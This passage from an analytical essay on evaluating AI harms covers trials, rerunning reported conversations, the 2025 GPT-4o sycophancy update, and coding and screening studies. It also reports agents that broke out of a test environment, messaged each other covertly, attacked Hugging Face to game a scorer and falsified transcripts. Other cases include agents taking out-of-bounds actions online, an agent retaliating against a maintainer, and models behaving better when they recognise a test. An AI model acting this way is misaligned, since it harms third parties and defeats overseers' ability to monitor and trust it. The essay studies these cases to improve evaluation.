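Their case against testing is weaker. Variation among people is a reason to recruit more of them and assign them at random, since the confidence interval already accounts for chance imbalances between groups. Descriptive reports have the same problem. The claim that ChatGPT gets people past a difficult step is causal, so anyone making it needs to know how many people get past that step without ChatGPT.

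Their rule for choosing the number of participants can leave a study with low statistical power. They suggest an AI group of about 1/*p* people, where *p* is the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failure. For a determined attacker who gives up after 1% of failures, that means 100 people, so that the study can detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. But 100 people have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). By the 3/*n* rule, a 95% chance requires about 300 people. For an attacker who gives up after half of failures, the rule gives an AI group of two.

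The rule also treats one person's repeated attempts as equivalent to single attempts by many people. The pilot allowed two attempts, but an attacker with a 1% chance of quitting after each failure would make up to 100 on average and would learn from them.

The disagreement with Righetti is smaller in practice than it looks. Romero-Severson and colleagues want large studies that show exactly where AI helps, then benchmarks based on those findings that developers can run on every new model. Carefully observing ten people is a sensible way to decide what a trial of 600 should measure.

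### Trials after release

A company with a live product can run an A/B test on its existing users, but it may measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic update of April 2025. If the company ends the test after two weeks and gives every user the winning version, it will also miss any harm that takes months to develop.

To look for slower harms, the company can keep a randomly chosen 5% of users on the old version for six months. With four million users, that is 200,000 people, enough by the earlier calculation to detect a doubling of a harm that affects one person in 10,000. The company still has to find out who was harmed. It may be able to tell from its logs that someone talks to the assistant every night, but it would have to ask them whether they have stopped seeing their friends, and the loneliest users may be the least likely to reply.

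A staggered rollout becomes a randomized trial if the company chooses the order at random. With forty hospitals, local flu outbreaks will tend to even out. Tossing a coin between Britain and Ireland in the earlier example wouldn't help much, because one of them would still have the worse outbreak. Assigning whole hospitals also suits a tool that colleagues discuss and share, since a doctor without it might otherwise pick up habits from a doctor who has it.

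The drawback is that patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, which reduces the effective sample size. If *m* patients come from each hospital and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the effective sample size is the total number of patients divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 100 patients from each of the forty hospitals and a correlation of 0.05, the 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 independent patients would.

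One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed regards phased rollouts as a missed opportunity, because companies often can't give a product to everyone at once. If server capacity or geography determines the order, researchers can treat the rollout as a natural experiment, but they then have to argue that the order had nothing to do with the outcome. Choosing the order at random would guarantee this.

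Researchers can also add new models to a trial that is already running. Righetti mentions a possible "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting participants as models come out. Each new participant could be randomly assigned to one of the current models or to the control group. Testing three models this way would take four groups, while three separate trials would take six. The analyst should compare each model only with controls who joined during the same period, because later controls have better search engines and more experience with AI. Active Site instead gave the new models to everyone in the AI group, which was simpler but can't separate the models' effects.

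Eventually there may be no suitable control group without AI. *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use the next generation of models with people who use the current one. This comparison is easier to run and matches the choice a company faces when it releases an update. But if each of five generations raises the success rate by a factor of 1.2, the total increase is a factor of about 2.5. Each trial could still be too small to detect the increase from a single generation. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees calls this a "boiling frog" problem. Keeping one early model available as a fixed comparison would help.

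### Harms that trials can't reach, and trials that would be wrong

Trials after release work best for harms that are fairly common, appear within months and affect the person using the product. They are little use for studying catastrophic misuse, because people planning an attack don't disclose it in surveys and a single success could be a disaster. Trials also miss harms that spread to users and non-users alike. If a chatbot's false claims about a vaccine circulate through a whole country, the difference between the two groups may be close to zero even if the claims do a lot of damage.

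Some feasible trials would be wrong to run. If the company has good reason to think that its March model gives dangerous advice, it shouldn't assign that model to people who would otherwise have the safer one just to measure the harm. The trial of the breathing machine for newborns shows the harm this can do when the earlier evidence is strong. Moving a random half of the users back to the old model is easier to justify, because it exposes nobody to more danger than they already face.

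Consent matters as well. Active Site's participants agreed in writing to take part, and an ethics board approved the trial, but people in an A/B test may not know that it exists. Few would object to an undisclosed test of page layout, but a company should not secretly test whether a more flattering assistant worsens the condition of people in a mental health crisis.

Researchers usually have better ways to study a suspected harm. They can replace the dangerous task with a harmless one, as the laboratory trials did. A company can also randomize an added protection, for example by giving half its users an extra warning before any advice about doses, so that nobody gets less protection than they already had. It should decide beforehand what result would end the trial early. A betting test like the one for complaints would let it check the results after every new case without increasing the risk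 of a false alarm.

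## Reproducing reported behavior in controlled tests of the model

Evaluators can check many claims about an AI system without recruiting participants. If a user reports that a health assistant told her to stop taking her blood pressure tablets, the company can rerun the conversation and see whether the assistant repeats the advice. The rerun can't show whether she followed the advice or whether it made her ill.

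### Running the conversation again

The company first has to save everything that shaped the answer: the full transcript, the exact version of the model, its settings (including how much randomness goes into each reply), the developer's hidden instructions, and anything the assistant had stored about the user from earlier chats. If the transcript is in the company's own logs, the company already knows the bad answer happened once, and it reruns the conversation to find out how often it happens and why.

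The company then gives the model the transcript up to just before the bad answer and has it write the next reply. Starting from the first message works less well, because the assistant's early replies would differ from the originals and the user's later messages would no longer fit them. One rerun proves little because the same input can produce different replies, so the company might generate 300 replies and have doctors grade them.

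Next, it repeats the test, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the assistant had stored a note that this user prefers natural remedies.

| What the company changed | Unsafe replies out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 (4.0%) |
| It used the February model | 10 (3.3%) |
| It removed the stored note | 1 (0.3%) |

The complaint arrived after the March update, but the February model gives the advice almost as often, so the update probably isn't the main cause. It may still have contributed, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −2 to 4 percentage points. Removing the note has a much larger effect.

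The 4% excludes the original bad answer, because that answer is why the company chose this conversation. The rate also applies only to this conversation, so it is weak evidence of how often the assistant gives unsafe advice to everyone else.

If all 300 replies are safe, the true rate of the behavior could still be as high as 1% by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, if 50,000 users a month had conversations much like this one, 500 of them could get the dangerous advice. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 replies, which a company can generate fairly cheaply. Grading them is harder, because doctors are slow and a grading model will make mistakes.

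Once the company has fixed the problem, it can use the conversation to test every later version. It should add variants with other drugs and other wording, and keep some of them out of training. Otherwise the next model may learn to answer this one question safely and go on giving the same advice about insulin.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI first described its sycophantic update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and published a longer account on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, stored memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to increase. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

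If that is right, testing one change at a time could have missed the problem. Suppose each of three changes alone leaves the share of flattering replies at 2%, but all three together raise it to 10%. An evaluator would find this only by testing combinations, and three changes make eight, including the one with no changes.

Before launch, OpenAI ran the new model through its offline tests, fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. The expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either. Some worried more about a change in tone and style. The A/B test suggested that users liked the model, and OpenAI released it over 24 and 25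 April.

According to Dai and colleagues' paper on aggregated reporting, the complaints began online, where some users said that ChatGPT had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and had validated conspiracy theories. Others complained of bugs or worse performance on quantitative tasks. Dai and colleagues think word of the problem spread so well because the problem seemed to affect everyone and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post.

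Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It did both before it fully understood the cause, which the earlier rule for acting early would support.

The speed of these changes would have made complaints hard to reproduce. Someone rerunning a conversation from Saturday would have reached the new model that evening, the same model with different instructions early on Monday, and an older model on Wednesday, although all three were called GPT-4o.

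A larger A/B test wouldn't have prevented the launch, because a randomized test can't reveal a harm it doesn't measure. Thumbs-up ratings were an especially unlucky choice of outcome because OpenAI had also used them in training, and a model trained partly to earn approval should do well in a test that measures it.

A controlled test could have measured sycophancy directly. For example, an evaluator could add a user's mistaken opinion to questions with known answers and count how often the model gives up the right answer to agree. Somebody has to think of sycophancy before testing for it, but people at OpenAI had already thought of it.

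After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioral problems, such as deception or personality issues, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback. The company still expects its tests to miss some subtler problems that appear only in use.

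### What the records of the July 2026 break-in established

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. Agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

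OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board the agents used to communicate. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

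The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, which gave the investigators evidence about motive. Many agents had exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They had read that it would check how they got their answers, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

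OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%) before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that hopeless tasks contributed to the break-in. But this evidence doesn't separate the effect of hopeless tasks from that of persistence, since OpenAI also found that the agents driving the incident were the ones that spent enormous effort on reasoning. A controlled test could separate the two by randomly assigning agents solvable or unsolvable exercises, with large or small limits on effort.

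Wijk and colleagues couldn't run any such test on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had withdrawn it and said that even its own researchers no longer had access. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the text because there was so much of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. Its analysis often reflected the point of view of the agents it was assessing.

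OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. A more serious restriction was that their agreement excluded questions about how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

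OpenAI looked into the first of these questions. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and communicated without permission. OpenAI says training then reinforced the probing, which may have made the model more likely to behave this way in July. That is plausible, but the evidence is a trend over time. To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without those episodes and compare the two.

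METR had asked for this kind of access before the results came out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal, under which investigators would run all the models involved, try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations and, for the most thorough investigations, remove parts of the training data to see what changed. METR had already documented 44 other incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A full investigation could take months, so it would suit only the worst incidents.

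OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behavior. A monitor adjusted in this way should do well on the records of the same incident, so the claim needs to be tested on new cases, and the test should also count false alarms.

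Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier cases. In late May, for instance, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. If the company had turned those observations into a standing test, it could have run it before restarting its evaluations on 7 July.

### Later tests of similar conduct

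After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model compromises computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The company found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Because OpenAI changed both at once, the result doesn't show which one lowers the rate. Testing each separately would take only two more conditions.

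A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because if 1,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise have compromised a system, 10 still would. In July, agents shared their discoveries, and over 90% of the 533 active on the message board as the attack grew soon joined it. A test that runs each agent alone would not detect this effect.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed similar conduct without trying to reproduce the break-in. During a cybersecurity evaluation from 25 to 28 July, AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people and organizations online, in 10 of 122 runs. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), reports that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

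AISI's figures include the total number of runs, which news reports of rogue agents usually lack. The overall rate of 8% is still hard to interpret because it combines seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs with such actions. If the runs were split evenly, at about 17 per model, Mythos 5 would have acted out of bounds in about half of its runs.

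AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so these rates don't apply to the products people use. But none of the agents had to break out of a closed test environment, and most of the actions came from another company's model, so the behavior isn't specific to OpenAI's models or to the flaws in how it isolated its tests. AISI hadn't set out to measure this behavior, so its result is best treated as a hypothesis to check in a test that defines unsanctioned actions in advance.

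Researchers can also base a controlled test on an incident from ordinary use. In one incident, a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. Anthropic (2026) cites the case as a warning sign in a study that tests for this kind of misconduct under controlled conditions. In such a test, researchers can give many agents the same rejection and count how many retaliate, without harming anyone's reputation.

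### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if its input suggests that it is being tested. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for explicit reasoning about how training or evaluation works, and the July agents did a lot of it. It made their behavior worse, because many already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that didn't exist. In a test of honesty or safety, the same reasoning could make a model behave better than it does with users.

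Suppose a model gives a certain kind of bad advice in 5% of real conversations, but recognizes 90% of reruns as tests and always behaves well in those. The expected rate of bad advice in the reruns is then 0.5%, and there is a 22% chance that 300 reruns will contain none. If the model recognizes every rerun as a test, the observed rate will be zero no matter how many reruns the company does.

A test built from real conversations is harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary use. The company draws a random sample of past conversations, removes private details, gives the new model each conversation through the user's last message, and grades the reply. Because the sample contains questions people actually asked, with their typing errors and missing information, it can also reveal faults that nobody would have thought to test for.

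Such tests need to be large. If 0.2% of replies to health questions are unsafe, as in the hypothetical February example, 1,000 conversations will produce about two unsafe replies. Detecting a doubling to 0.4% with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold takes about 12,000 conversations per model version. The company can reduce this number by sampling more heavily from risky topics and weighting the results to match ordinary use.

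The user's next message was a response to the old model, so this method can test only one reply at a time. It won't detect a model that becomes more flattering over an hour of conversation. For agents, the company also has to imitate the websites and programs the agents were using, and a poor imitation may let the model recognize that it is being tested.

People can supply live questions instead, as they do on LMArena, a public platform that ranks models using visitors' feedback. Dai and colleagues note that it is meant to compare models rather than describe their faults in detail. If visitors prefer flattery, it could also share the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test.

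Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it identified a scenario as a test, but clues in the scenario may affect the model's behavior without appearing in that reasoning. Varying the clues is a better check. If the rate of bad advice rises when the evaluator replaces an obviously invented patient with a realistic one, the earlier tests were probably too optimistic.

### Other reasons a behavior may not come back

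A rerun can also fail because it leaves out something that caused the original behavior. OpenAI says stored memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a general effect. Someone who pastes a friend's question into a new account won't have the friend's stored memory, and may get a sensible answer.

Very long conversations are also difficult to reproduce. The early accounts of delusions described exchanges lasting weeks, and a tester who copies only the last message leaves out everything that led up to it. Records can also be incomplete. Most of the transcripts from the July incident were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments had restarted.

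Companies also retire models, so outsiders can't test complaints about the April 2025 GPT-4o update unless OpenAI gives them access to that version. Users who complain about an assistant often don't know which version they used. GovAI's proposal that the law specify which data developers must preserve would help. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to the agent. Without them, the victim of an attack may not know which company's model was involved.

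A failure to reproduce a report doesn't refute it. Suppose an outside researcher has only a screenshot of a dangerous answer and thinks the assistant is equally likely to give such answers often or never. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that her setup lacks whatever produces them. If 300 reruns turn up nothing, the probability that the assistant often gives such answers falls from 50% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.5), or 23%. Another 30,000 reruns of the same setup would leave it at about 23%, so she would do better to ask the user for the rest of the conversation.

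## Questions studied both with deployment data and with trials

For a few questions, researchers have both deployment data and a randomized trial, so they can check one against the other. The results agreed fairly well for AI in breast screening but poorly for online advertising. Studies of chatbots and coding tools are harder to compare, because the deployment data and the trials mostly measured different things.

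### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The project combined an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use with a four-week randomized trial.

To analyze ordinary use, the researchers ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, looking for emotional cues such as pet names or requests for support. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared its heaviest users with a random sample of its users. The heavy users' conversations contained more of every kind of cue. Even among heavy users, most people showed each cue rarely or never, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations.

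The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users over three months. For most, the share of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell, but for a few it rose. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether ChatGPT or something else in those users' lives caused the rise.

OpenAI recruited volunteers for the trial because the researchers thought that people should have to opt in to experiments on their emotional well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the trial. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

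| Comparison | Did chance decide? | Result after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Either voice instead of text | Yes | For the same time spent, slightly less loneliness and less emotional dependence on the chatbot |
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | Yes | For the same time spent, slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence |
| More time spent instead of less | No | More loneliness and dependence, less socializing with people |
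| A chatbot instead of none | Nobody went without one | Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly, perhaps because of the season or holidays |

The differences between the randomized groups were small. Voice lowered loneliness by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale and dependence by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. There were 16 comparisons, two of mode and two of topic for each of four outcomes. If the 5% threshold is divided by 16 to account for multiple comparisons, the lower dependence with voice is still statistically significant, but none of the differences in loneliness is.

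These comparisons are also weaker because they are made "for the same time spent." People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text. Someone who types for six minutes a day is therefore keener on ChatGPT than most of the text group, while someone who talks for six minutes is typical of the engaging-voice group. Comparing the two brings back some of the confounding that randomization removed. It also leaves out any harm that voice does by keeping people talking longer. A company deciding whether to offer voice would do better to compare the groups as assigned.

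Both parts of the project linked heavy use to emotional dependence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants in the trial also chose how much time to spend with ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. A trial could test whether heavy use does harm by randomly assigning some people a daily limit. It would need a group without a chatbot to show how chatbots affect loneliness overall.

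The logs and the trial differed on whether emotional cues are more common in voice conversations than in text. In a separate sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most of the classifiers found these cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, ChatGPT's own messages contained the cues more often in text than in either voice, and the results for users' messages were mixed. The gap in ordinary use is therefore probably due in large part to who chooses voice and what they want to talk about. The comparison isn't exact, because the trial gave both voices custom personalities and told many participants what to discuss. Still, an analyst who had only the logs could easily have attributed the gap to the voice feature itself.

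### Experienced programmers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. The programmers first listed the tasks, and METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

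The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster. After finishing, they still thought it had made them 20% faster. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that tasks would take 38% to 39% less time.

Listing the tasks beforehand mattered because AI can increase the amount of code written without increasing the work done. With AI, programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour they had expected a task to take. The tasks also took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. A manager who tracked lines of code would have concluded that AI was speeding these programmers up.

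The result may not apply to other programmers. Those in the study had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they had less to learn from the AI, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues expected that AI might help much more on small, new projects. The tools are also out of date, since most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that, with AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable.

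Programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the programmer holds back those three, the trial will show a saving of only 5%.

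Other problems arose after randomization. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI for a task.

METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, although its first trial had shown how wrong programmers can be about their own speed. Task selection is a better argument because it would make the measured speedup too small.

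### A company that wanted twice as much code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

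The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used developers who hadn't changed their use of AI to estimate the general trend. The answer depended heavily on the details:

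| Method | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 compared with April 2026, without adjustment | 109% |
| Each developer before and after starting to use AI, allowing for one company-wide change in June 2025 | 42% |
| The same, allowing for company-wide changes every month | 22% |
| New users compared only with developers who hadn't started yet (two methods) | 14% and 18% |
| An initial jump plus growth with accumulated use, allowing for company-wide changes every month | 46% |

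He and colleagues prefer the last figure. They argue that the methods in the fourth row, whose results were not significant at the 5% level, count some of AI's effect as a general trend because developers' AI use increased over the same months. This is reasonable if AI caused the trend. But a developer having a productive year will also accumulate more AI-written code, so the 46% may include some productivity that led to AI use rather than resulted from it. He and colleagues describe the link with accumulated use as an association. A range of about 14% to 46% describes the evidence better than any single estimate.

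They also tried to find out whether better models explained the growth. Output seemed to jump when new models came out, but it jumped as much in August 2025, a date they chose because no relevant model came out then. They therefore couldn't use the data to separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use.

Developers knew that the company was counting pull requests, so they had a reason to split their work into smaller ones. He et al. found no sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose along with the total number of pull requests. The growth in length is weaker evidence than it seems, because programmers in METR's study wrote more lines for the same task when they used AI. A developer using AI could split one task into two pull requests, each longer than the single one they would have written without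 it.

The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the work of reviewing them. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, but gradual damage to the code might not show up in that figure.

### Why the coding results differ

METR measured how long each task took, while He and colleagues counted pull requests per month. Both the slowdown and the increase in output could be real, even for the same person. Suppose a programmer works 120 hours a month on tasks that take two hours each, finishing 60. With AI, each task takes 19% longer, but she can work on two at once, so she finishes about 100 a month.

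The tools and the code also differed. METR's first trial tested tools from February to June 2025, while the company's developers used much better models over the following ten months. The company also had many newer collections of code, where starting to use AI raised output by 44%. In its older collections, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI was less useful on mature projects, though the newer collections also used more modern programming tools.

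Other sources give even higher figures, for other outcomes. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, based on 5,305 records of seven METR staff working with an AI coding agent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which METR regards as a loose upper limit. People choose which tasks to give an agent, and some of those tasks may not have been worth doing by hand.

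METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time they saved. In METR's example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data might save many hours of manual work, but the value could be small if she would never have built it by hand. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, respondents reported creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's first trial showed why such estimates need to be checked against another source.

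O'Reilly also cites data from CircleCI, a company that sells tools for testing and releasing software. Activity on its service rose 59%, but the amount of work reaching the main version of the code fell 7% for the median team, so two measures of output from the same logs can move in opposite directions. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show that AI caused either change.

| Source | What it measured | Result with AI |
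|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Time to finish a task | 19% longer |
| METR's second trial, returning programmers | Time to finish a task | 18% shorter, but uncertain |
| METR's second trial, new programmers | Time to finish a task | 4% shorter, but uncertain |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer per month | About 14% to 46% more |
| METR's agent records | Estimated time without AI, divided by time spent | 1.5 to 13 times |
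| METR's survey | Workers' own estimates of the value they created | 1.4 to 2 times |

A company could measure time and output in one trial by randomly choosing which teams get a new AI tool first and counting finished projects, hours worked and later repairs. Programmers would have little reason to hold back tasks from the trial, because each team would have the same tools for all its work.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

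Breast screening is a closer match because a trial and an observational study both counted the cancers that radiologists found with and without AI. The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned women to have their X-rays read by two radiologists or processed through an AI system. The AI system determined whether each X-ray needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas.

In the German study, PRAIM, radiologists decided for each examination whether to use AI. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used the software. The software marked X-rays that looked clearly normal and warned radiologists who were about to pass an X-ray it had rated highly suspicious.

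| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided whether to use AI | Chance | The radiologists |
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (before adjustment, 6.4 and 6.0) |
| Women called back per 1,000, with and without AI | 22 and 20, in an early analysis | 37.4 and 38.3 (before adjustment, 44.5 and 38.4) |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not among the published results |

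AI increased detection by 29% in MASAI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The MASAI counts imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 50%. The adjusted increase in PRAIM was 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%), so the two results are compatible. They need not be identical, since the studies used different software in different ways. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% in MASAI, whereas two radiologists still read every X-ray in PRAIM.

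The German result depended on the adjustment. Without it, AI would have seemed to increase detection by only 8% and to lead to 16% more women being called back for further tests. Radiologists used AI more often for X-rays that the software had marked as normal, which made up 59% of the AI group and 53% of the other group. The AI group therefore had easier cases and fewer cancers to find. Some pairs of radiologists also used AI more than others, and pairs differ in how readily they call women back.

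Eisemann and colleagues could adjust for both factors because they had unusually complete records. They knew who had read each X-ray, and the software had rated every X-ray, including those whose readers never saw the rating. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group.

PRAIM's researchers checked the adjustment by running the same analysis on a fake intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8% and concluded that no confounding remained. This conclusion is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. A leftover bias of 10% is compatible with this result and would account for more than half of PRAIM's 17.6% estimate. The result from MASAI is better evidence that the estimate is roughly right. An independent check is especially useful because some of PRAIM's researchers worked for Vara,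 which makes the software.

The studies differ more in the types of additional cancer AI found. In PRAIM, AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which was not statistically significant. In MASAI, most of the additional cancers were invasive. The difference could come from the software, how radiologists used it, or bias in PRAIM.

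More detection is useful only if it finds cancers that would otherwise have caused harm. One test is whether fewer cancers turn up between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 12% fewer such cancers in MASAI's AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. They had planned to accept the AI system if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly passed. The trial suggests that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers, but not that AI reduces the number of cancers that appear between screenings.

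Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but some of this increase could be misleading. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the cancers that appear later, which here is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI had found the same number at screening without reducing the number that appeared later, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. Finding harmless cancers would therefore raise sensitivity too. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since most of the additional cancers in MASAI were invasive.

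The size of a trial matters even for a common disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the first 80,033 women, MASAI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. PRAIM had almost six times as many women, but its result depends on adjustments that MASAI did not need because it assigned women at random.

### Hormone therapy after menopause

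Medicine's best-known conflict between the two kinds of evidence is about hormone therapy and heart disease. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for decades, women taking hormones had about 40% less heart disease than women who had never taken them. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to a combination of two hormones or a placebo. In 2002 it reported 29% more heart disease in the hormone group.

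Women who took hormones tended to be healthier and wealthier, which explains some of the conflict. Qureshi and colleagues also mention survivorship bias. If hormones cause heart attacks soon after women start taking them, a comparison of long-term users with other women can miss those heart attacks, because the women who had them have died or stopped taking the drugs.

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008), Hernán, Alonso and colleagues reanalyzed the nurses' records by emulating the trial. They compared women who were just starting hormones with similar women who weren't, and counted heart disease from then on. The women who started had 42% more heart disease in the first two years (95% confidence interval, 8% less to 120% more) and 4% less over the whole period (22% less to 18% more). These estimates are much closer to the trial's than the original 40% reduction.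 The researchers attributed most of the remaining difference to how long the women had been past menopause and how long each study followed them.

The reanalysis shows that an analyst can get a very different result from the same records by starting the count at the right time. It is weaker evidence that observational studies can predict a trial's result, since the researchers already knew what the trial had found. Its confidence intervals are also too wide to establish an early danger without the trial.

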